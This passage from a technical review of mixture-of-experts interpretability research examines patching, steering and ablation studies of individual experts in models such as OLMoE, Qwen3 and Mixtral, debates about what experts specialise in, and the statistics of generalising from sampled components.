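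They chose the layer and expert on 128 facts and tested the choice on another 128. They considered only experts that ran on at least half of the first set, to avoid picking one that had done well on just one or two facts. They also compared the chosen expert with other experts active on the same prompt, which is a much stricter test than comparing it with inactive experts.

| Average on the 128 test facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral 8x7B |
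|---|---|---|
| Layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from the expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In the Qwen model, expert 69 accounts for about half of the layer's rescue. Its contribution depends on the particular fact, since patching in its output from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032. When the researchers redrew the split between the two sets of facts and varied the minimum number of facts an expert had to run on, they selected the same expert in all 25 versions.

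Part of the expert's advantage comes from the size of its output. Its advantage over the active expert with the closest router weight was 0.459, but this fell to 0.188 when Lu and colleagues scaled both contributions to the same length. The output's direction still matters, but less than the first figure suggests.

The absolute effect is also modest. The noise lowered the score difference by 5.70 on average. Restoring all of layer 44 recovered about 16 per cent of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered 8 per cent. The true answer never became the model's first choice. This expert contributes to recalling the facts but isn't enough on its own. Copying its damaged output into the normal run could test whether the model needs it.

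In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one. Restoring both selected experts gave a rescue of 0.461, about the same as restoring the whole layer, but this is nearly guaranteed because the layer's output is the sum of the two experts' contributions. A more informative comparison used the 70 facts for which the noise had changed the selection. On those facts, restoring the original pair gave a rescue 0.176 higher than the average for the other possible pairs among the experts involved. Lu and colleagues conclude that a layer's rescue may be attributable to a set of experts but not to any single one. Patching only whole layers would not have revealed any such difference between the two models.

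### Forcing and rewriting experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak tried several interventions on the same kind of expert. Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 8,192 experts, each with a single neuron, so each expert reads one direction and writes another. They labelled each expert by the words its output direction promotes. The router places tokens and experts in a shared space and selects the experts nearest to each token.

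Moving tokens towards an expert for time words, such as "before" and "after", raised the probability of these words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 per cent. Moving tokens towards an expert for geographic words raised the probability of those words on 35 of 39 prompts, with a median increase of 56 per cent. But moving a token changes its distance to every expert in the layer, so these results show the effect of a region of the routing space rather than of one expert.

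Blocking single experts gave mixed results:

| Expert's label | Change in the probability of matching words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Geography | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Discourse connectives | −0.4% |

On the test prompts, the router rarely selected the two experts that had almost no effect. Yet steering towards number words had raised their probability by 63 per cent. So the model can use this route to produce number words, but on these prompts it doesn't depend on the blocked expert to do so.

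Ternovtsii and Bilak also report that blocking a random expert had no effect, but this control is weak. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random expert is almost never running, and blocking an inactive expert does nothing, whatever its function. A better control would be to block another expert that was active on the prompt.

In their cleanest intervention, the researchers rewrote an expert's output direction without changing the routing to that expert. Doing this to the geographic expert cut the probability of geographic words by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. This is good evidence that part of that probability depends on the expert's output. The researchers caution that experts in production models, which have many neurons each, may behave differently.

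Athmaram and colleagues studied experts of that larger kind. To force an expert into use, they added 8 to its router score in each of layers 16 to 31. They chose one set of target experts using Chinese words about religion, then measured the probability of English religion words, so the effect could not come from repeating the same tokens. The English words became about seven times as probable as with random experts, and their probability rose on 54 of 60 prompts.

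But it was still under 1 per cent, and the generated text hardly changed. Whether the experts "suffice for religion" depends on whether Y means a shift in probabilities or a text about religion.

Adding 8 to the score not only selects the expert but also gives it an unusually large weight. The router's top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, while the forced expert's weight was about 0.96. Since the weights in this model sum to one, the other seven experts shared the remaining 0.04, so the intervention nearly removed them. Forcing random experts has the same side effect, which makes it a suitable control. When the researchers set the religion experts' weights to a more natural 0.42, the probability of religion words was still 3.45 times its ordinary level, though the result on a second list of religion words was not statistically significant. At a weight of 0.125, an equal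 share, the effect disappeared.

### Averages that hide subgroups

An average effect can be real even if the causal claim is false for most of the data. If removing an expert raises the loss by 1 nat on 8 per cent of tokens and does nothing on the rest, the average rise is 0.08 nats, which is about the largest that Engmann and colleagues found in the earlier layers of OLMoE. A rise of 0.08 nats on every token would give the same average, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the average alone.

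*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE latent that seemed important across a whole set of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". On inspection, the latent was involved only when the repeated name came first in the opening pair, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The note's other example is steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The average behaviour moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

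Expert 69 in the Qwen model looks like a milder version of this. Lu and colleagues break down its rescue by the type of fact:

| Type of fact | Test facts | Average rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | 1.387 |
| Administrative location | 6 | 1.240 |
| Country | 6 | 1.073 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 1.012 |
| Native language | 12 | 0.427 |
| Continent | 6 | 0.292 |
| Position played | 6 | 0.042 |
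| Genre | 7 | 0.018 |

The first four types make up 22 of the 128 test facts but supply about 44 per cent of the total rescue. The expert did no better than other active experts for genre, and it did worse for positions. "Expert 69 supports factual recall" is therefore too broad, and "expert 69 helps to recall places" fits better, although continents are an exception. But this narrower claim comes from looking through small groups after the experiment, so it would need testing on new facts before anyone relied on it. The research note warns that a researcher who keeps dividing the data until the effect looks uniform will eventually succeed by chance. It recommends reporting the variance along with the average, which at least alerts readers that the effect may not be uniform.

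### Several mechanisms for the same data

More than one mechanism may perfectly match the results of every intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either.

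The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons changed the output exactly as changing the step would. A claim about mechanism requires this kind of test, and 159 different matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

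When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained a single network on more logic functions at once, up to about four.

It is unclear what this implies for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which constrain an explanation far less than the enormous variety of text a language model handles. But a language model also has vastly more parts from which to build rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. That seems right for someone who only wants to suppress an output. It seems weaker for someone who wants to know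 what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because two mechanisms that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree there.

A researcher can look for inputs on which the leading explanations differ. Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE promotes closing brackets inside LaTeX mathematics, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that it tracks the structure of the expression. It might instead promote closing brackets wherever the text looks like dense mathematics, while other components determine whether one is needed. Both explanations fit the published examples, but they differ on a formula whose brackets are all closed. An expert that tracks structure should stop promoting closing brackets there, whereas one that only detects mathematical text should continue.

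## What experts specialise in

Interpreting expert 17 as a specialist in closing LaTeX brackets assumes that an expert has one describable job. Researchers disagree about whether this is generally true, and they have given at least five answers about what experts specialise in.

| Answer | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Subject domains | Tokens from one subject, such as biology or code, go mainly to a few experts |
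| Token types | A given word or symbol goes to the same experts in any text |
| Fine-grained tasks | Each expert promotes a narrow set of next tokens, even if its inputs vary |
| Unrelated sets of micro-domains | Each expert handles several narrow categories that have little in common |
| Geometry of the hidden states | Tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts, and the groups need not match any human category |

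(A token's hidden state is its residual stream in the form that the router reads.) The geometric answer is mostly a claim about why routers divide tokens as they do, so it could be true alongside any of the other answers. The answers conflict most over whether a typical expert has one role or many unrelated ones.

### Subject domains and token types

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues measured how Mixtral, an open MoE model, divided text among its experts for each part of the Pile, a large collection that includes research papers, code and medical articles. They saw no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" and thought that routing followed syntax more closely. The same year, Xue and colleagues found that in OpenMoE, a series of open models they had trained, a token tended to go to the same experts whatever its context. But Muennighoff and colleagues reported that in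 OLMoE, texts from different domains were routed to clearly different experts.

Mixtral may have been unusual in how little its experts specialise. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think this is because of "sparse upcycling", in which developers build the experts from an already trained dense model.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they calculated

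preference = share of the expert's tokens that come from the part / share of all tokens that come from the part

If GitHub code makes up 5 per cent of the text but 20 per cent of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for it is 4. This equals the expert's rate of activity on GitHub divided by its overall rate, so an expert that runs on one token in eight can't have a preference above 8. If experts divided the Pile between them, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. In layers 4, 12 and 20, most preferences were close to 1, although some experts strongly preferred code or research papers.

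An expert's preferences must average 1 when weighted by the size of each part of the Pile, so only their spread is informative. The spread was small, which is good evidence that experts don't divide text by its source. It is weaker evidence against specialisation by domain in general, since the model's domains might not match the Pile's parts, as Lasy and colleagues accept. Zhuo and colleagues also object that the label applies to a whole document, while the router chooses experts for each token. For example, a mathematics problem can contain a lot of story, and this kind of count treats all of it as mathematics.

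Token types do better, at least in early layers. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts would run on each token of gpt-oss-20b from the token alone, from the token and the one before it, and from the active SAE latents. These are the average F1 scores:

| Layer | Token | Token and previous token | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
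| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

Predicting that every expert always runs would score about 0.22. In layer 4, two tokens predict routing almost as well as the latents do. By layer 20, they predict it much less well than the latents, so most of what the router uses there must come from the wider context. Layer 16 is an exception, probably because the SAE reconstructs that layer worst. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the token alone scores 0.564 and the latents 0.740, so token identity seems to matter more in that model.

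Wang and colleagues saw the same change with depth when they put the word "apple" into everyday text and into code. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b sent both uses to largely the same experts, and the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model hadn't been trained for long enough.

### Fine-grained tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that both of the older answers are incomplete and that experts carry out narrow operations. They sort the labels from their pipeline into four main roles:

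- Morphological experts complete words. Expert 57 in layer 1 of OLMoE runs on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes fragments that continue rare chemical terms.
- Syntactic experts continue grammatical constructions. Expert 0 in layer 15 of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu, runs on "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike".
- Semantic experts supply the vocabulary of a subject. Expert 3 in layer 4 of OLMoE works mostly in legal and patent documents and promotes "patents", "applications" and "inventor".
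- Operational experts keep text well formed, as the LaTeX expert does.

They also describe "hyper-specialized" experts. One in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran, with its provinces, counties and districts.

The semantic role is hard to distinguish from domain specialisation, the view that the taxonomy is supposed to replace. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that experts with this role come close to being domain experts. They also base the taxonomy on chosen examples and don't report how many experts have each role.

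#### Specialisation scores

Their quantitative evidence doesn't use the labels. They group the model's vocabulary into k clusters, using the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores. With k = 10, one cluster holds word stems of all kinds. With k = 5,000, there is a cluster for bees and honey and another for ghosts, witches and other supernatural beings. For each expert, they compare its distribution over the clusters, P, with the average distribution for the layer, Q:

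S = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the clusters. S is 0 if the expert's distribution matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions have no cluster in common. They then subtract the score an expert would get by drawing the same number of tokens at random. They calculate S once for the tokens the router sends to the expert and once for the tokens its output promotes.

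Suppose a layer promotes four narrow clusters equally, and a coarser grouping merges them into two pairs. An expert that promotes both clusters in one pair scores 0.31 at either level, as a domain expert should. An expert that promotes one cluster from each pair scores 0 at the coarse level and 0.31 at the fine level. That is the pattern Herbst and colleagues expect from a task expert, and the LaTeX expert has it:

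| Clusters | LaTeX: input | LaTeX: output | Role-playing games: input | Role-playing games: output | Spelling: input | Spelling: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The other two are expert 59 in layer 14, which promotes role-playing game jargon, and expert 60 in layer 9, which responds to fragments of spelling. Across OLMoE, the output scores rise sharply in the late layers, and the score for 5,000 clusters becomes much higher than the score for 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that deep experts are mainly task experts.

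Some of that gap would appear for almost any expert, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can raise S but never lower it. (This is only roughly true here, since the clusterings for different values of k don't nest exactly.) The size of the gap is informative, but even a large gap doesn't distinguish tasks from topics. The games expert has nearly the same profile as the LaTeX expert, even though role-playing games are a subject, because ten clusters are too coarse to show so small a subject. The scores are therefore decent evidence that late experts promote narrow sets of tokens, but much weaker evidence that a task unites each set.

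The low input scores are also hard to interpret, because the clusters contain tokens without their context. The games expert has a low input score because it receives mostly words like "and" and "of", but the score would be just as low if the router sent it those words only in texts about games. The logit lens is noisy in early layers, so the rise in output scores with depth may partly reflect better measurement.

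### Unrelated sets of micro-domains

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts specialise but think that a typical expert specialises in several unrelated things. For example, they describe one expert as active on C and C++ preprocessor directives and also on spices and herbs. They call this the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, by analogy with superposition in neurons, and contrast it with a Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, in which similar micro-domains go to the same expert.

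Their main evidence is the number of groups among each expert's 20 most predictive latents. They had a language model explain each latent and sorted the explanations into about 50 clusters by meaning. A single domain predicts a count of 1. If the latents fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, the expected count would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The averages, 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, fall between the two predictions. Those layers are the deepest that the researchers tested in each model.

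The counts are hard to reconcile with each expert covering a single domain, but they are compatible with each expert having a main theme. If nine of an expert's 20 latents shared a cluster and the other eleven were scattered at random, the expected count would again be 10.8. That expert would have one substantial specialism and many unrelated latents, rather than ten or eleven small specialisms. Publishing the number of latents in each expert's largest cluster would distinguish between these two cases.

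The prediction of 1 is also strict, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. The method also assigns each latent to only one expert, so three experts that all handle code must divide the code latents between them, which leaves room in each expert's top 20 for latents on other subjects. The benchmark of 16.6 is probably a little too high, because real clusters differ in size. If five of them held half of all the latents, 20 random draws would cover about 13.4 clusters. A better benchmark would come from repeatedly drawing 20 latents at random from the real clusters.

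Lasy and colleagues also found that they could predict routing better by keeping more of the latents active on each token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score rose from 0.280 with one latent to 0.789 with 128. They infer that routing depends on many distinct concepts. The result does show that one latent is rarely enough to predict routing, but the router could equally be combining many related latents.

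#### Interference

They give two theoretical reasons to expect unrelated sets. The first concerns interference between features:

1. Text has far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them.
2. Features that share neurons interfere with one another when they are active together and hardly at all otherwise.
3. Micro-domains from the same subject are active together more often than micro-domains from different subjects.
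4. Training favours arrangements with little interference, so the router learns to give each expert unrelated micro-domains.

The first two premises seem sound, but the third depends on what "together" means. An expert processes one token at a time, so features can interfere inside it only if they are present at the same token. Java import statements and loop conditions often appear in the same file but rarely at the same token. The conclusion also leaves out a benefit of grouping similar micro-domains: they could share much of the same computation.

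An expert's 20 latents fall in fewer clusters than a random set does, which suggests that this benefit matters. If interference were the only factor, related latents would tend to be in different experts, and the 20 latents would fall in at least as many clusters as a random set. So another factor probably brings related micro-domains into the same expert.

#### Load balancing

The other argument starts from the penalty that developers use to even out the load on experts:

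1. The penalty is high if a few experts receive most of the tokens in a training batch.
2. One text is mostly about one subject, so a small batch covers only a few subjects.
3. If each subject had its own experts, a small batch would overload some of them and leave the rest idle.
4. The router therefore learns to spread each subject over many experts, and each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects.

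The argument depends on small batches. OLMoE's training batches had 4 million tokens, which would normally cover a wide range of subjects, and OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss. But developers can calculate the penalty on small slices of a batch. Wang and colleagues cite research by Qiu and others (2025) in which models trained that way used the same experts for inputs on different topics.

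Even if every premise holds, it follows only that subjects must be spread over experts. The inputs that reach one expert could still have something in common. For example, a router could balance the load by sending closing brackets from every subject to one expert and verbs from every subject to another. The argument therefore counts against experts specialising in subject domains, but it supports specialisation in token types or tasks as much as in sets of unrelated inputs.

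### Themed experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Several research groups have found experts that seem to specialise. Lasy and colleagues mention experts that run more often on particular languages, small sets of experts whose removal switches refusals on or off, and a study that removed half of a model's experts but kept most of its coding ability. They argue that such results show that an expert is involved in something, but not that it does nothing else. For example, an expert may run often on Spanish text even though Spanish makes up only a small part of its activity.

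Answering this requires measuring how much of an expert's activity belongs to its theme. The closest figure is the share of an expert's latents that fit its theme. Zhuo and colleagues put this at 86.7 per cent for the Java expert, expert 50 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose latents include "Java import statements" and "JDBC generated keys" (JDBC connects Java programs to databases). If most experts were like this one, the unrelated-sets view would be wrong, at least for this layer and for experts' outputs. But Zhuo and colleagues chose this expert, and the three others with such figures, to illustrate fine-grained division of labour.

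An expert can specialise in Java and still handle only a minority of the Java. About 1.9 per cent of the latents sampled from the other 127 experts were also about Java. If every expert dominated the same number of latents, the others would together hold 127 × 1.9 = 241 Java latents for every 87 held by expert 50, so expert 50 would hold roughly a quarter of the total. The true share could be quite different, because experts dominate different numbers of latents and GPT-5.5, which judged the explanations, may have misclassified some of the 1.9 per cent. The label of expert 47, "Chinese Java source code and technical documentation", also suggests that Java is divided among experts. This could help to explain why the Pile analysis found so little concentration by source even though themed experts exist.

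The complete list of labels for layer 30 supports both sides. Many name a single theme, such as "coordinate and Euclidean geometry" or "food chemistry and nutrition". But at least a dozen join things with no obvious connection:

- "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" (expert 3)
- "mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology" (expert 62)
- "programming string manipulation and recipes" (expert 70)
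- "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" (expert 111)

There may well be more mixed experts than the labels indicate. The nine-word limit and the prompt's statement that "a few experts" carry several unrelated themes may both have discouraged GPT-5.5 from naming more than one theme per expert.

GPT-5.5 then sorted the 128 labels into eleven domains. The largest are computing with 28 experts, text form with 21, and mathematics and reasoning with 20. Three of the domains aren't subjects: text form, language, and entities and identifiers, which together have 36 experts. Text form includes experts on punctuation, delimiters and garbled characters, which fit the view that experts specialise in token types or tasks better than the view that they specialise in domains. The domains also make the experts look more uniform than they are, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to classify an expert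 with several themes by its main one.

The overlap between experts' sets of latents is better evidence that the experts are real groupings. Most pairs of experts share almost no latents. Of the 20 pairs that overlap most, 19 are from the same domain, compared with 12.8 per cent of all pairs. The shared latents make up a median of only 12.3 per cent of these experts' sets, so they probably don't fully explain the similar labels. Experts 57 and 69, for instance, both handle JavaScript, and experts 83 and 105 both handle punctuation. So many same-domain pairs would be unexpected if experts were arbitrary collections of latents.

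### Routing as geometry

Wang and colleagues approach the question from the router. A router multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix P to get a score for each expert, so for two tokens

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too. They tighten this bound by considering only the directions along which real hidden states vary most, and they check the relationship on tokens from five models. They conclude that specialisation is a property of how the model arranges its hidden states, not of the routing mechanism.

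The inequality works in one direction only. Tokens with very different hidden states can still get similar scores, because P may ignore the directions in which they differ, and this happened in all five models. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar use of experts, but the results support only sufficiency. Even that is approximate, because a tiny score change can swap two experts that are nearly tied for last place.

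The router also seems to contribute something to specialisation. Suppose a hidden state had two entries, one for the topic and one for the part of speech. A router that used only the topic entry would sort tokens differently from one that used only the part-of-speech entry. Developers train the router's weights, P, along with the rest of the model, so the router partly determines which differences between hidden states affect where tokens go.

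A second result in the paper depends on this. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ varies. They show, in a simplified setting, that a load-balancing penalty pushes the router towards giving every expert the same score from μ. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the choice of experts, so μ in effect has no influence on routing. As this predicts, hidden states in gpt-oss-20b became more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores did not. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without such a penalty, showed no sign of the effect. But its developers also used a different training algorithm, and its hidden states did not become more alike, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

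The geometric account fits well with coarse differences between domains. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts from the same collection had more similar hidden states than texts from different collections. A domain could therefore have its own typical set of experts simply because its hidden states lie close together.

#### Sixty per cent overlap

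One study argues against human-readable specialisation by comparing which experts handle individual solutions to mathematics problems. It took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from the February 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition, and recorded which experts in three MoE models handled each solution. For each solution, it found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. It measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one.

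Solutions by different models to the same question overlapped by about 60 per cent. Solutions by the same model to different questions overlapped by about the same amount, and repeated solutions by one model to one question overlapped much more. Who wrote the solution therefore seems to affect routing about as much as which question it answers. (The abstract describes this more loosely, as a comparison with "entirely different questions".)

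This is some evidence against the idea that experts track the content of a problem. It reveals little about whether they specialise in broad domains, since every text is competition mathematics, and it is consistent with experts handling syntax or formatting, because models differ in style. The figure of 60 per cent is also hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets. Two random sets that each contain three-quarters of a layer's experts would overlap by 60 per cent on average, while two random halves would overlap by 33 per cent.

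#### Prompts and answers

Routing can also change once a model begins to answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the routing diverged as it worked on its answer to the question. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, selected using a single paragraph they had written themselves. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four topics, but by much more on texts that included the model's answers.

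They suggest that the last layers are preparing the opening of gpt-oss's answers, which is the same for every prompt. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker without chat formatting, and they did not find a comparable collapse in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't reason before it answers. So the collapse probably occurs only in some models. Where it does, a study of prompts alone could miss what a late expert is for.

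### Committees, combinations and paths

Some researchers think the single expert is the wrong unit to study. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Yan Wang and others, 2026) describes a "standing committee", a compact group of experts that receives most of the routing weight in every domain, with more specialised experts at the edges. Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who cite two other studies with similar observations, offer a geometric explanation in which the committee responds to what the hidden states of all the texts have in common, such as syntax. They also point out that these studies used short benchmark questions, mostly under 200 tokens. Benchmark questions tend to share a format, which might make the committee look more universal than it is.

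A standing committee can exist even though no small group of experts dominates the latents in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30 of that model, the ten experts with the most latents account for 20.1 per cent of all links between experts and latents, where an even split would give 7.8 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues count a latent once however often it is active, while the committee finding concerns routing weight. An expert that runs on nearly every token and supports a few very common latents would therefore belong to the committee but account for few of the links.

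Lasy and colleagues suggest two other units: the set of experts that runs on one token and the path of experts that a token follows through the layers. A combination can have a clear meaning even if its members don't. Suppose two of three experts run on each token. Experts A and B run on Java, A and C on recipes, and B and C on theology. Each pair then handles a single subject, even though every expert handles two unrelated ones.

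In real routing, the combinations of experts carry a lot of information. Wang and colleagues cite security research showing that the record of which experts ran can leak the content of a user's query. But the combinations are still hard to describe. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so 10 million tokens from gpt-oss-20b would average 278 for each possible set in one layer. In OLMoE, which has 4.4 billion possible sets, the average would be far less than one. Only some sets will be common enough to study, and the problem is much worse for paths because the possibilities multiply from layer to layer. Lasy and colleagues propose these units for future work but don't test them.

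Groups of experts chosen by their effects are more manageable. For example, Lu and colleagues found that a pair of Mixtral experts helped to recall facts, although neither expert could be credited alone.

### Which disagreements remain

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things.

| Evidence | Models and layers | Routing or output | Typical or peak activity |
|---|---|---|---|
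| Labels by Herbst and colleagues | Eight layers of OLMoE, three each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Output | Peak |
| Cluster counts by Lasy and colleagues | Layer 15 of OLMoE, layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b | Routing | Typical |
| Themes by Zhuo and colleagues | Layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Output | Typical, but rare latents count as much as common ones |
| Overlaps by Wang and colleagues | All layers of three MoE models | Routing | Typical |

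An expert could satisfy both the task view and the unrelated-sets view, because the two differ on both measures. The router might select the expert for ten unrelated kinds of input, while its output is large for only one of them. Labelling the expert by its largest outputs would then give a single task, and counting the latents behind its routing would give ten clusters. On this reading, the label "closes LaTeX brackets" is accurate for expert 17 when it is most active but leaves out most of the occasions when it runs.

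Another possibility is that the inputs only look unrelated. Lasy and colleagues cluster latents by the meaning of their explanations, but an expert might group tokens that need the same operation. The spelling expert in layer 9 of OLMoE receives pieces of Maldivian names, Malawian names and the name of a financial website. Sorted by subject, these could fall into several clusters, although the expert seems to do much the same thing with all of them. Lasy and colleagues raise this question and leave it open, but they lean towards the view that experts apply several separate operations depending on the input.

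Layer 15 of OLMoE would be a good place to test this, because both groups have already studied all of its experts. For each expert, a researcher could take the tokens on which each of the 20 latents is active and check what the expert promotes there. If expert 17 promotes closing brackets for all 20, the task view is right about it. If it promotes brackets for three and something different for each of the others, the unrelated-sets view is right. If it promotes brackets for three and its output is close to zero for the others, the router often selects it when it has little effect. The labels from Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that the answer will vary between experts.

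Researchers also disagree about how much of routing people can describe. Wang and colleagues expect specialisation to be at least as hard to understand as hidden states, and they see no reason for similarity in a model to match human judgements of similarity unless developers train for it. RouterInterp's descriptions are a partial counterexample, since they predict routing much better than lists of common tokens do. But they still make many errors, with average F1 scores of about 0.6 on OLMoE and 0.5 on gpt-oss-20b. It isn't yet clear whether longer descriptions and better autoencoders would fix these errors, or whether the rest of the routing follows distinctions that have no short description in words.

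## From a few components to the whole model

Most of the evidence about what experts do comes from a few layers of a few models, but researchers often draw conclusions about experts or models in general. "Some components do this", "most components do this" and "the model works this way" are all general claims, but each needs different evidence.

One sound example is enough to show that some components behave a certain way. Cammarata and colleagues needed only ten hand-picked neurons to show that some neurons in an image network detect curves. A claim about most components is a claim about a proportion, so it needs a random sample or a complete count. To claim that the whole model works a certain way, a researcher has to show that the components they understand account for most of what the model computes. Even a perfect random sample of components can't show this by itself, because a few unusual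 components may account for much of the computation.

Claims about a few components can easily turn into claims about the whole model. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in half of OLMoE's layers, which is good evidence about proportions in those layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they covered three of 48 layers, or 384 of 6,144 experts. In their discussion they suggest that language models function as "modular toolboxes", which is a claim about how the models work. It may be true, but a high score for a label doesn't show how much of the model's computation the label accounts for.

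### Population, list and quantity

A claim about "most components" is precise only once the researcher has specified the population it covers, the list they sampled from, and the quantity they are estimating, such as the share of experts whose labels pass a test or the average F1 score.

Anyone can list all the experts in an open model, so researchers can sample from the whole population they want to study. Features are harder to sample because researchers want to know about the features that a model represents but can only draw from the latents of a particular sparse autoencoder.

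In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A random draw of 100 latents from that SAE would therefore include about 65 dead ones.

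The list can also include the same thing several times. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If all of these are interpretable, San Francisco counts eleven times towards the share of interpretable latents in the largest SAE and once in the smallest, although the language model hasn't changed. So "most latents are interpretable" is a different claim from "most features are interpretable", and neither covers features the SAE missed.

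### What thirty experts can show

Suppose a researcher draws ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers, as Herbst and colleagues did for their trigger-target test, and all 30 pass some test. If a share p of experts would fail, the chance that 30 independent draws all pass is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives nearly the same answer. The bound hardly depends on the size of the population, and would be much the same if each layer had 64,000 experts instead of 64.

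The sample size here is 30, the number of experts, even if the researcher tried 20 prompts on each. Treating the 600 prompts as independent draws would give a bound of 0.5 per cent, which is far too low, because the 20 prompts for each expert all test the same label.

Independence is a safe assumption if the researcher only wants to know about the 192 experts in those three layers, since random drawing guarantees it. It is less safe for a claim about layers of this kind. Experts in the same layer share an input and a router, and they learned their roles alongside each other, so ten results from one layer may partly repeat one another. The standard correction is

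effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 10.7

where n is the total number of experts drawn, m is the number from each layer, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two experts in the same layer, here 0.2. The sample is then worth about 11 independent draws, and the bound rises to about 24 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it would be worth only three draws and the bound would be 63 per cent.

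The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real value cannot be estimated from 30 passes. It would matter less if the researcher drew two experts from each of 15 layers, which would take the same amount of work. A correlation of 0.2 would then leave an effective sample of 25 and a bound of about 11 per cent.

The 10 and 24 per cent figures don't cover the 13 layers that the researcher left out. Herbst and colleagues used layers 4, 9 and 14, which are evenly spaced, so they were presumably chosen deliberately rather than at random. If every expert in the other 13 layers failed the test, the 30 results would be the same, but the failure rate for the whole model would be at least 832 out of 1,024, or 81 per cent. Nobody expects that, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from outside the sample.

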